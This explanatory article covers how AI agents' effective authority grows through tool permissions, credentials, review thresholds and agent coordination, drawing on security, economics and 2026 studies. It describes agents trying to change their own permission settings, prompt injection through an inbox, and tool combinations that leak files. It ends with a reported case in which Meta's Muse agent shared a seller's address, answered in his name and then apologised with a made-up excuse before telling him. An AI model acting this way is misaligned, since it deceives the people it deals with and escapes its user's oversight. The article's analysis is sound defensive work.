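# How deployed AI agents gain authority: tool permissions, escalation thresholds, workflow roles and coordination between agents

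## AI agents and the settings that decide what they may do

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions such as running code, sending messages or moving money. A chatbot without tools can only produce text, which a person then has to act on. An agent with the right tools can handle a customer complaint by looking up the order, finding that the parcel never arrived and refunding the customer.

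What an agent may do depends only partly on its model. Two companies can run the same model but let only one of their agents delete files. They control this through settings: which tools the agent can use, whose account it works under, when it has to stop and ask a person, and which other agents it can call on. People keep changing these settings after an agent is in use, often just to save time, and the agent can end up deciding far more than it did at first without anyone having decided that it should.

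### The model and its harness

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) proposes that a harness must have four parts: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result; a set of tools; some way to manage what text the model sees; and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Code that rejects any refund over $50 counts as a control by this definition, but an instruction to "never refund more than $50" does not, because nothing stops the payment if the model ignores it.

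The model can reach a payment system or a disk only through the harness. It produces a tool call, structured text that names a tool and the values to use, and the harness runs or refuses the call. To reach an outside system, the harness usually needs a credential, such as a password, key or digital token, to prove it is allowed access. For a sensitive call, the harness may first show an approval prompt, a question that a person must answer before the call can run.

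Harnesses often also keep a memory, which is text that persists between sessions. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds the model's standing instructions from several modules, including memory and the rules on safety and policy. Notes from earlier sessions can therefore appear in the same block of text as the owner's rules.

Some harnesses also let an agent start subagents. *RocketSmith* (2026) defines a subagent as a child agent that has its own instructions, its own working text and a subset of the tools, and that returns only a summary of its final answer to the parent. In software work, according to *Beyond the Model* (2026), one subagent might locate a fault while others write the fix or verify it. This keeps the parent's working text short, but the parent has to act on the summary without seeing the details of the work.

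### A refund agent, one refund at a time

In a hypothetical example, an online shop gets 10,000 refund requests a month and uses an agent to handle them. The agent can read order and delivery records, pay refunds through the shop's payment service and reply to customers. At first, it pays refunds of up to $50 on its own and passes larger requests to staff, who review and decide each case.

| Refund size (constructed example) | Requests per month | Average | Total per month | Who decides at the start |
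|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 | 6,000 | $25 | $150,000 | The agent |
| $50 to $200 | 3,000 | $100 | $300,000 | Staff |
| $200 to $1,000 | 800 | $400 | $320,000 | Staff |
| Above $1,000 | 200 | $2,000 | $400,000 | Staff |
| All requests | 10,000 | $117 | $1,170,000 | |

So the agent in this constructed example decides 60% of the requests, but these account for only about 13% of the money. The 200 largest requests are worth more than two and a half times as much as the 6,000 smallest combined, so an agent's share of cases can be very different from its share of the money.

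Suppose a customer of this shop writes that a $38 lamp arrived broken.

1. The harness assembles the text that the model will read: the customer's message, the shop's instructions, the list of tools and any memory.
2. The model returns a tool call to look up the order. The harness runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.
3. With the order confirmed, the model returns a second tool call: pay $38 to the card that the customer used.
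4. The harness compares this call with its permissions, which are recorded rights to use a tool or resource directly. The amount is below $50, so the call may go ahead. Had the customer wanted $140 back for a coat, the harness would have stopped the payment and put the case in front of staff.
5. The harness sends the payment request, together with the agent's credential, to the payment service. The service runs its own check on whether the credential is valid and covers refunds.
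6. The money moves. The harness passes the confirmation to the model, which writes a reply to the customer instead of another tool call, and the loop ends.

The permission check in step 4 is well documented for Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule shows an approval prompt, and an allow rule lets the call run. Anthropic explains that the harness checks the rules in that order and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. If the agent tries to run a project's test suite and no rule covers it, the prompt shows the exact command and a short description. The user can approve the command, reject it, or approve it and tell the harness not to ask again about commands of that form.

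The harness applies these rules regardless of what the model has read or concluded. A limit that a user types into the conversation is less reliable. In the mode where an automated reviewer checks actions, the reviewer treats "wait until I review before deploying" as a reason to block a deployment. But it finds that sentence by rereading the conversation each time, and the harness condenses conversations that grow too long. Anthropic warns that condensing can remove the message that set the limit, and recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

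Step 5 is easy to overlook because a second organisation does the checking, and it may know much less than the first. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe an assistant that prepares a report and sends it to a client. Reading the records, passing them to an outside processing service, sharing the draft with a reviewing agent and delivering the result each need their own authorization, because the right to read a document does not include the right to send it anywhere. They also show how a user's limit can be lost before the request reaches the mail service. The user permits one summary to go to one recipient, but the system turns this into a credential that permits sending mail in general, so the mail service accepts a message to anyone.

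The hypothetical refund agent could have the same weakness. If its credential covers refunds of any size, only the harness enforces the $50 limit, and the payment service would accept a request for $5,000.

### Who can change the settings

The developer of the harness can use a software update to change who reviews an agent's actions for many users at once. Claude Code used to start in a mode that asked the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August a second model, the classifier, would by default review actions in place of the user. The company reasoned that users approved 97% of prompts anyway, a rate that suggests many were clicking out of habit. The change began with the individual and team plans, and by November it covered interactive terminal sessions on every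 plan. People who had set their own default kept it.

Claude Code reads settings from several places, and those that an organisation manages centrally override whatever a team or an individual has chosen. An administrator can therefore fix the starting mode or switch off the classifier mode. Lists work differently from single values. Anthropic notes that the harness combines the lists of allowed actions from different files, so each file can add entries but cannot remove another file's. The agent may take any action that at least one file allows, unless a deny or ask rule applies.

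Users constantly make smaller changes. When a user picks "don't ask again" for a command, the harness writes a standing permission into a settings file, and the agent can then run that command without asking in future sessions anywhere in the same code project. By June 2026, in Anthropic's usage data, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule by hand, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for a command or used a mode that skips prompts. These are programmers on their own machines, so the figures may not carry over to a bank or a hospital, but they show that users commonly widen an agent's permissions in the middle of other work.

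The administrator of a connected service also helps decide what an agent may do. In the constructed shop, whoever runs the payment account can widen what the agent's credential covers without changing the harness. Changes to a service can alter what an existing permission allows. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside company while its name and inputs stay the same. Every rule in the harness still matches, but the agent now discloses data it did not disclose before.

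Sometimes the agent can change a setting itself. Claude Code keeps its rules in ordinary text files, which programming agents routinely edit, and most changes take effect without a restart. Anthropic therefore protects the settings folder. In auto mode, the classifier reviews any attempt to write there, even when an allow rule would cover it. The classifier also blocks the agent from typing into its own terminal window to operate Claude Code's menus, which Anthropic counts as an agent changing its own permissions. The mode that skips prompts removes the folder's protection. According to Anthropic's mid-2026 count, a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

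### Whose account the agent uses

Many agents use the credentials of a person's account. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, relayed reports from its members that AI assistants at private equity firms log in to email and document systems as one of the firm's partners to examine possible acquisitions. Members also described insurance companies whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The systems record each action as the person's. The cases are unnamed and come without counts, so they show that the practice exists in serious settings but not how common it is.

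Running an agent under an employee's account is convenient. The account already exists and opens the right systems, and an agent on the employee's laptop can run under it. Nobody has to ask an administrator for a new identity and work out what it should cover. But the agent then gets whatever access the employee has. If the hypothetical refund agent ran under the store manager's login, it would have the manager's refund limit and perhaps access to payroll.

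In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes widely used security guidelines, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST used the paper to ask industry how systems should tell agents from people, how to tie an agent's actions to the human who authorised them, and what should happen to access rules when an agent gets new tools. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses.

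NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post by two of the agency's identity specialists, says it has quickly become common for people to hand their own logins to agents. The post objects that this destroys accountability, because nobody can afterwards tell the person's actions from the agent's. It recommends treating agents as "first-class entities", each with its own identifier, credentials and access rights, bound to the user or system that operates it. It is just as critical of long-lived access keys, which are often the fastest way to get a trial running. Such a key works for anyone who obtains it, and people tend to leave copies in configuration files and logs.

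NIST says companies can do much of this with existing standards. Consumer agents are harder because the business an agent deals with has no control over the agent's identity and may be unable to tell it from the customer whose password it uses. Detailed guidance is still to come. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page run by NIST's NCCoE, offers a summary of the comments and invites more.

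Microsoft gave similar advice in July 2026, recommending that each agent have a dedicated identity, a named owner and a written purpose. The company's security staff added that teams often fail to settle whether an agent acts under its own identity, under access that a user has lent it, or under some mixture. After an incident, investigators may then be able to tell from the logs which tool ran, but not who authorised it or under what role.

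A separate identity makes an agent's actions traceable and lets administrators restrict it, but its permissions can still become too broad. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. The team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants more write access than it had intended, without revisiting the original design. The constructed refund agent starts with tighter restrictions, with its own account at the payment service and a $50 limit in the harness.

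### Four kinds of change

Four kinds of change to a setup like this can increase an agent's effective authority, meaning the effects it can have in practice without a person examining and deciding the case.

- A new tool permission lets the agent act directly on something that was out of its reach, as when the constructed shop allows its refund agent to issue store credit.
- A changed escalation threshold, the rule that says when an agent must stop and hand a decision to a person, moves cases from people to the agent, as when the shop's $50 becomes $200.
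- A wider workflow role gives the agent a more decisive step in a process, for example approving refunds where it used to draft a recommendation.
- Changed coordination links the agent to other agents, which may hold permissions that it lacks and can act on what it sends them.

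## Effective authority and how it differs from permission, capability and autonomy

An agent's effective authority covers every effect it can have under its current settings, through any sequence of actions, without a person at any step examining the particular case and making a decision about it. This includes effects that the agent causes through others.

The words "in practice" mean that effective authority depends on how people and other software behave, as well as on the written rules. If a refund needs a manager's signature and the manager signs everything, the refund is within the agent's effective authority. The word "can" means that effective authority includes effects the agent has never caused. The refund agent in the constructed example has authority to pay $45 on a fraudulent claim, even if it has rejected every fraudulent claim so far.

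Deciding what counts as examining a case is harder. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for joint research by people and AI, treats human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence, ask for further checks and override the recommendation in practice. A reviewer who could do all this but clicks "approve" without opening the file has not examined the case either.

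The definition combines an idea from computer security with one from economics.

### Permission and authority in computer security

In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) distinguishes permission, a direct right to use an object such as a file, from authority, the ability to cause effects either directly or through other programs. Miller adapted the distinction from Bishop and Snyder (1979). In Miller's example, a program called Alice has permission to write to the file that lists a computer's user accounts. Another program, Bob, doesn't, but it has permission to send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever text Bob sends, Bob can change the file, so Bob has authority over it despite having no permission to write to it.

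Bob's authority depends on Alice's permission to write, Bob's permission to talk to Alice, and Alice's compliance with Bob's requests. If a programmer rewrites Alice to reject some of the text Bob sends, Bob's authority shrinks even though no permissions have changed.

An administrator who wants to know whether Bob could ever reach the file therefore needs more than the current permissions. Checking only those is trivial, but Miller calls it unsafe because it misses indirect access. The administrator can't get an exact answer, because it depends on everything the programs might do. Assuming that every program passes on all the access it can is easy and never misses a danger, but it rejects many harmless arrangements. Miller prefers to use what is known about how some of the programs behave, which is still safe and gives fewer false alarms. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou,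 Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these ideas, using a small model programming language.

Ordinary software often has far more authority than its job requires. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro compare two ways of copying a file on a Unix computer. The `cp` command receives two file names and must find the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. With `cat`, the user's command shell can open the two files first and pass them to the program, which then needs no other file access to make the same copy. The constructed shop can similarly give its agent a credential for refunds in general or one for only the order in question.

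Alice could also be a person. If a clerk enters whatever an agent recommends, the agent has authority over the clerk's records. But people rarely comply every time, so the agent's authority depends on how often the clerk accepts its recommendations without checking.

### Formal and real authority in organisations

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a model of this. They call the right to decide formal authority and the effective control over decisions real authority. The model has a principal, such as a chief executive, and a subordinate, such as a division manager. (Economists call the subordinate the "agent", a usage much older than AI agents.)

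The two have to choose one of several projects, which all look alike until somebody investigates. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate learns the same with probability e. An informed principal picks the project best for the principal. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate proposes a favourite and the principal approves it, because some projects are disastrous and choosing without information would be worse. If neither is informed, no project is chosen.

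- The principal's own choice prevails with probability E.
- The subordinate's choice prevails with probability (1 − E)e.
- No project goes ahead with probability (1 − E)(1 − e).

With E = 0.3 and e = 1, the subordinate's choice prevails with probability (1 − 0.3) × 1 = 0.7. The principal could overrule the subordinate every time, but the subordinate in effect decides 70% of cases.

Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the principal's expected profit is EB + (1 − E)eαB, where B is the profit from the principal's favourite project and α is the fraction of B that the principal can expect from the subordinate's favourite. In the example, the principal gets 93% of B if α is 0.9 but only 65% if α is 0.5, even though the subordinate has the same real authority in both cases. So an agent with a lot of authority may do no harm, but the principal depends heavily on it making good choices.

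Three assumptions limit how well the formula applies to AI agents. The first is that information is all or nothing, whereas a reviewer who skims a case for twenty seconds is partly informed. The second is that the subordinate's preferred option benefits the principal on average, which fails if an attacker has taken control of the agent. The third is that an uninformed principal can do no better than approve. Aghion and Tirole note an exception to this: if some of the serious options would lose money, and the subordinate can prove which ones, the principal can withhold approval until the subordinate has ruled them out. A shop could likewise refuse any refund request that arrives without a delivery record, even if its staff know nothing else about the case.

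E and e also depend on each other in the model. The principal investigates less when the subordinate is better informed or wants similar things, which is plausible for people who supervise AI. The subordinate works harder when the principal interferes less, because the subordinate is then more likely to get the project they prefer. It's doubtful that this second effect carries over to AI agents, since it depends on the subordinate's private stake in the outcome.

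Overload lowers E. Aghion and Tirole describe principals who oversee so many activities that they lose control and approve many poor projects. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the same problem for AI, where organisations need to know how many agents one expert can oversee without becoming too tired or making too many errors.

### Capability and autonomy

In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) distinguish three things that can change after deployment. Competence is what the agent can infer or plan. Affordance is what the harness lets it express as an action, for example through a file tool. Authority is what effects the surrounding system will permit on the user's behalf. A model might be competent enough to plan a bank transfer but have no transfer tool, or it might have the tool but a credential that the bank rejects.

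Capability in the everyday sense is close to what they call competence. In computer security, "capability" also means a reference that carries permission to use the thing it refers to. They define authority by what the system permits, but effective authority also depends on what human reviewers do.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds two distinctions. In one example, a trading agent has standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000, but an $8,000 order still has to wait for clearance from the compliance department. An order can also have every approval and still fail because the account is short of money. Shajari calls this a matter of feasibility, and it leaves the agent's authority unchanged. Shajari uses "effective authority" to mean the authority that current evidence justifies, whereas in the descriptive sense defined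 above, an agent can have effective authority that nobody could justify.

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, found that Claude Code was working on its own for longer. More autonomy does not necessarily mean more authority. A programming agent that works all night in a sealed test environment is highly autonomous but has almost no authority over anything outside it. An agent can also have a lot of authority with little autonomy, for example if it runs once a day, when a clerk presses a button, and then pays every invoice in the inbox.

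The two are connected when a limit applies to each action separately. A $50 limit on each refund does not stop an agent from paying forty $50 refunds, or $2,000 in all. The longer it runs unattended, the more it can pay out, unless someone has also limited the total.

### Expansion, contraction and incomparable change

Shajari treats authority states as partially ordered, which means that some pairs have no ranking. One state contains another if it is at least as permissive in every respect. A change is an expansion if the new state contains the old one, a contraction if the old state contains the new one, and incomparable if each state permits something that the other forbids.

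Shajari's description of a state has eleven parts: the permitted actions, the resources, the scope of action, value or risk limits, the level of autonomy, the right to delegate, required human approvals, the environments in which the agent may run, operating constraints, obligations and the period of validity. With so many parts, many changes can be incomparable. The same ordering works for effective authority if one compares the sets of effects that the agent can cause without a person deciding.

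Suppose the refund agent in the constructed example can also cancel orders that haven't shipped. The shop then raises the refund threshold from $50 to $200 and removes the cancellation tool. The agent now decides 9,000 refund requests a month, worth $450,000, instead of 6,000 worth $150,000. But it can no longer cancel orders, so neither its old authority nor its new authority includes all of the other.

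Someone could rank the two states by how much money the agent controls. If it could previously cancel $100,000 worth of orders a month, that total rose from $250,000 to $450,000. But a shop that cares more about customers losing orders they wanted might rank the states the other way, and a single score would hide that choice. Zhang and Zhang subject an incomparable change to the same conditions as an expansion, so removing one power does not offset adding another.

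### Hard cases

The definition is most useful when the list of permissions doesn't show what an agent actually decides. Suppose the constructed agent attaches a recommendation to each of the 4,000 monthly requests above $50, and staff used to examine them all. As the work piles up, they start reading only 30% and approve the agent's recommendation on the rest. The agent now decides 2,800 more requests, which raises its share of all requests from 60% to 88%. If the unread requests are a random sample, its share of the money rises from 13% to 74%, even though its permissions and the $50 threshold haven't changed.

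The agent's effective authority also depends on which cases the staff skip. If they examine all 1,000 requests above $200 and approve the 3,000 below that without checking, the agent decides 90% of the requests but only 38% of the money.

Connecting a tool can expand an agent's effective authority even if no task uses it. Suppose the shop connects a tool for changing delivery addresses, for a project that it then drops. The agent's logs look the same as before, but its effective authority has expanded because a misreading, or a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's email, could lead it to use the tool. In Zhang and Zhang's terms, the agent can exercise more authority, though its tasks need no more than before. If the address system rejects the agent's credential, however, only the affordance has changed. Zhang and Zhang also warn that a tool that reads files and one that sends data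 over the network may each look harmless but can together leak the files.

Suppose an agent searches a bank's records and writes a summary of each loan application for a loan officer, but can't approve loans or change records. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI that supports decisions, and argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. If the loan officers read only the summary, they are in Alice's position, and the agent causes loans to be made through them.

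The agent has effective authority over the officers' decisions if they examine nothing besides its summary. If they also check other evidence, it only informs them, as a newspaper informs its readers. The bank could test this by giving officers old applications with summaries that lean in opposite directions. If their decisions usually follow the summary, the agent is effectively making them. Adding explanations or confidence scores may not help much, since *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* notes that they have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI.

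The most disputable case is a better model working under old permissions. Zhang and Zhang hold that greater competence doesn't change its authority, because the surrounding system permits the same effects. That is right about the outer limit on those effects, but within it a better model can find sequences of actions that its predecessor would have missed. People may also check its work more or less closely.

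The second effect follows from Aghion and Tirole's model, in which the principal investigates until the marginal cost of investigating equals (1 − αe)B. As e rises, (1 − αe)B falls, so E falls too. As a made-up example, let α be 0.9 and let the marginal cost be B × E/(1 − E), which grows without limit as E approaches 1.

| Constructed illustration | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent is informed (e) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
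| Chance that the principal is informed (E) | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Chance that the agent's choice prevails, (1 − E)e | 0.41 | 0.83 |

The agent's effective authority doubles without any new permission. The size of the increase depends on the invented cost of checking, but authority rises whatever that cost is. Checking less may be sensible, because the better model deserves more trust, but it still expands the agent's authority, and a person who reads only the permission list would not see the change.

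### Measuring effective authority

A useful measure of effective authority covers at least the effects the agent can cause, the share of its decisions that no person examined, the value at stake and how far the effects can be reversed.

Nobody can list the reachable effects exactly in the general case. Zhang and Zhang explain that an agent allowed to run commands could run almost any program, and no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will eventually do. Outside services are also opaque. Zhang and Zhang recommend an estimate that errs on the high side, much as Miller does.

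In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a credentials file. They then worked out which combinations of participants could bring about each outcome in 13 configurations of three programming agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They counted an AI reviewer as a separate participant. The last column below uses their results for eight of the configurations but counts only human reviewers, because effective authority depends on whether a person decides.

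| Configuration | Outcomes the system can reach | Of these, outcomes that need no person |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask (the user reviews) | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, Auto (an AI model reviews) | 597 | 597 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 |

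Moving Codex from Auto to Full Access adds only two outcomes to those it can bring about, but raises the share that the main agent can bring about alone from 53% to 100%. The earlier move from Ask to Auto removes human involvement by replacing the user with an AI reviewer. That reviewer may still block many bad actions, so Auto and Full Access are not equally risky.

Restricting one tool can achieve little if the agent has another that does the same job. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the agent's ordinary file editor but leaves the command line, which the agent can also use to edit files. Chen and colleagues found that the agent could therefore reach the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode. Gemini's Plan mode removes the command line, and the number of reachable outcomes drops from 552 to 76.

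These counts are minimums, because the researchers may have missed a route. They also weight every outcome equally and don't reflect differences in how carefully reviewers check. In Codex's Ask mode, 279 outcomes need the user's approval, but that approval may be only a reflexive click.

An organisation could estimate the share of decisions that people really examine by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones, with a safeguard that stops them from taking effect. Approval logs alone are not enough, because they look the same whether a reviewer agreed after careful thought or out of habit. If the constructed shop's staff caught 12 of 40 planted errors, that would suggest an E of about 0.3, although the sample is so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.45. The result would also depend on skill as well as attention, since a reviewer may read a case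 closely and still miss the error.

Field data show the same gap between a reviewer's presence and attention. Anthropic's autonomy study estimated that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard and that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, though that person may examine every action or almost none.

Value is easy to measure for refunds but hard to measure for most other work. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated the value of tasks by comparing them with freelance job postings, and found that the typical task's value rose by about 25% over seven months. This is a reasonable measure of how much work people hand over, but a poor measure of what could go wrong, because a task that a freelancer would do for very little money, such as deleting a company's database, can cause serious damage.

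Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its autonomy study appeared irreversible. A small share of actions can still account for much of the risk, just as the constructed shop's few largest refunds account for much of the money. Actions are also often reversible only for a limited time. The shop can cancel store credit until the customer spends it, so someone has to notice a mistake before then, which is less likely if nobody examined the original decision.

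## New tool permissions

An agent usually gets a new permission only after someone connects a tool or clicks a button, so the change is fairly easy to notice. The permission's scope is harder to see. Permission to send messages can let an agent send a home address to a stranger, and permission to search files can include the folder where someone keeps passwords.

### How an agent gets a tool

Many tools work through a connected account, such as a user's email. To link the account, the assistant and the email provider usually use OAuth, a standard that lets one application use part of an account at another service without learning the password. The user logs in at the email provider and sees a list of scopes, which are named categories of access such as reading or sending mail. If the user agrees, the provider issues a digital token for those scopes, and the harness attaches it to later requests.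 The provider checks whether the token covers each request, but it has no record of the task the user had in mind.

Other tools come from tool servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect an agent to them, so developers don't have to write new connecting code for every service. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. The harness fetches the list of tools and shows it to the model. When the model produces a tool call, the harness passes it to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 such tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

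*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) explains that the MCP specification requires the user's application to get the user's consent before running a tool. But the protocol has no way to limit that consent to particular inputs or to withdraw it later. Each application's developers have to build those controls themselves, and many offer only "Allow Once" and "Always Allow".

An allowlist, such as Claude Code's allow rules, names the tools or commands that the harness may run without asking the user. An entry can cover one exact command or every command that starts with a certain word. A user who broadens an entry to avoid prompts also allows everything else that matches it.

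Agents also inherit credentials, such as logins that a programmer had stored on a laptop for other purposes. Nobody grants the agent this access, and no permission screen appears.

Finally, users install skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires them. Some skills add new tools. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Ziling Zhou, 2026) describes a programming agent that its owner has approved for writing and testing code. The agent then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and all its credentials stay valid. Other skills add no permissions, only instructions for using a command line the agent already had.

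### One action, one session or indefinitely

A one-time permission covers a single action. A session permission lasts until the user ends the current piece of work, and a standing permission applies to later actions until it expires or someone removes it.

Even one-time consent can cover many actions if the user approves a whole task. In ordinary software, a user agrees to an action, and that consent ends once the action is done. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one task given to an agent can set off a cascade of smaller actions across several services, including retries and fallback plans that nobody described to the user.

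Sessions can also last longer than users expect. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June. New sessions of Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer, started without the permissions of earlier ones. But reopening an old session restored its permissions, and the researchers found no way inside the app to revoke access to a folder after granting it.

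The Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, apparently because an automated reviewer had inferred permission from the user's request. Users could rule this out only by blocking the tool. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission. Its agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely. A user who checked only the chat mode's settings would have misjudged what the agent could reach. These products change quickly, so the details may no longer hold.

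Standing permissions save the most time, but they are the hardest to judge in advance because the user is agreeing to inputs that don't exist yet. They can also stay in force long after the project they were granted for has ended. Users should at least be able to remove them easily, but only six of the 21 research designs that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission after first setting it.

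### Permissions that cover more than their labels suggest

An agent with permission to use a command line can effectively do anything its account is allowed to do. Similarly, an agent given a browser with saved logins can press any button on any site where the user has an account.

Tools whose names suggest a narrow function can also grant broad access. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to answer a product inquiry. The agent requests permission to search the sales folder for prices, and the user, tired of prompts, clicks "Always Allow". Later the agent uses the same tool to search the user's entire home directory. The harness doesn't prompt the user again because it recorded permission for the tool, regardless of folder. Some harnesses let users tie such a rule to one project, but this only controls when the rule is active, so the tool can still search everywhere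 while the agent works on that project.

The same can happen with a tool's actions. If one tool both lists and deletes files, permission to use it for listing also covers deletion. In one real session that the researchers collected, an agent that had been working in one project's folder later deleted a folder from another project.

The risks of combining tools are easier to miss. Zhang and Zhang warned that tools that look harmless alone can leak private files when used together. In the product inquiry example, the agent finds sensitive files in the home directory, compresses them and emails the archive, using only permissions the user granted.

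An agent might do this by mistake, or because of a prompt injection, which is text planted in an email or web page that the model treats as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues note that an inbox the agent has permission to read is also a place where strangers can leave such text. A stranger with no access to the user's files can then use the agent's access. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

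Reviewing each new tool separately gets less reliable as tools accumulate, because two tools together might allow something that neither allows alone. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. Longer sequences add more possibilities.

A credential can also grant more access than the task requires. To review one public bug report on GitHub, an agent may receive a token that opens every repository the user has exposed through that tool, including private ones. A better prompt in the harness wouldn't be enough, because anyone who obtains the token can use it elsewhere. The user has to ask GitHub for a narrower one. Michael and Roesner mention a survey of 18 web agents that found a similar mismatch, in which the access that takes effect is broader than what users select on the screen.

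### Tying a permission to a fingerprint of the tools

A tool can also change while keeping the same name. Zhou and Zhang describe one that began forwarding data to an outside company. Zhou proposes catching such changes with a hash, a short string calculated from a longer text that almost certainly changes if the text does.

1. When a principal approves an agent, software lists all of its tools, with the version of each and a hash of its source code.
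2. It hashes the whole list and writes the result, H(approved), into the agent's digital certificate.
3. Whenever the agent requests a credential, a verifier calculates H(now) from the tools that the agent currently has.
4. The agent gets the credential only if H(now) = H(approved) and it passes the other checks. Otherwise, the principal has to approve the new list first.

The agent's memory and conversations don't affect the hash, so ordinary work doesn't invalidate the certificate. Zhou tested the system on a team of five agents. It detected an added tool and a tool that had been altered but kept its name, neither of which an ordinary OAuth check would catch. It raised no false alarms in 630 legitimate tool calls and added about a hundredth of a second to a one-minute run. The system's designer chose these planted attacks, so the test shows that the mechanism works as intended but gives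 little evidence of how often it would help in practice.

The fingerprint misses several of the problems above. If a tool's source code is secret, the hash covers only its public description, so the supplier can change the code without changing the hash. Zhou suggests rerunning earlier work and comparing the results. That would catch a tool that starts giving different answers, but probably not one that gives the same answers while sending a copy of the data elsewhere. For a command line, the hash confirms only that the agent has one, not which commands it will run. The hash also doesn't track data moving between approved tools, so an agent whose tool list hasn't changed can still read a private file and email it.

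Frequent updates create another difficulty. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools that each change weekly would need about 520 new signatures a year. Computers can produce these easily, but a person who had to examine ten updates every week might soon approve them without looking. The proposed remedy includes wildcards that accept, for example, any version 2 release of a search tool. This reduces the work by letting in new code without a new decision, which the fingerprint was supposed to prevent.

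### The Muse keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new personal agent, Muse, handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. Muse asked for permission to message interested buyers. According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, a Czech report on the case, Muse let him grant the permission once or permanently, and Robb chose "Allow Always". He had entered his address as the pickup location, and Muse's message template included it.

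Robb told the Associated Press that he had expected Muse to check with him before it shared that information or accepted an offer (*He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a Guardian investigation, reports that a buyer called Usman asked whether a keyboard was still available and immediately got a yes. Muse agreed on a price and sent him the address. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* describes Robb's screenshots, which show a pickup window between 8 and 10 in the evening and the buyer arriving at about 9:15. Usman had brought his wife and daughter. When he wrote that he was there, Robb's account automatically replied at 9:27, "Yep, I'm here!"

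Robb knew nothing about this. Usman waited for about 20 minutes, left without the keyboard and gave Robb a negative review. An hour later, Muse apologised to Usman in Robb's name and made up an excuse about being busy. It didn't tell Robb what had happened until after the apology. Usman had believed throughout that he was talking to Robb.

Reports differ on the keyboard's price. Daily Pakistan's *AI Agents 'Out of Control' as Meta AI Muse sells Item* gives $10, and The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address* gives 15 Canadian dollars, which may be the same sum in two currencies. The Los Angeles Times report gives no price for the keyboard, but it describes a separate mistake, which Meta acknowledged, in which Muse suggested that Robb would take $100 less than his stated minimum for another item.

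Muse departed from an instruction in the pricing case, but in the keyboard case it seems to have acted within a permission that Robb had given without realising how much it covered. According to SiliconANGLE, Muse's security layer, Sentinel, looks for an existing policy that authorises an action and asks the user only if it finds none. "Allow Always" would have created such a policy for Marketplace messages, including those that accept an offer or give an address. Mint cautions, however, that the screenshots don't establish exactly why Muse treated the pickup as approved.

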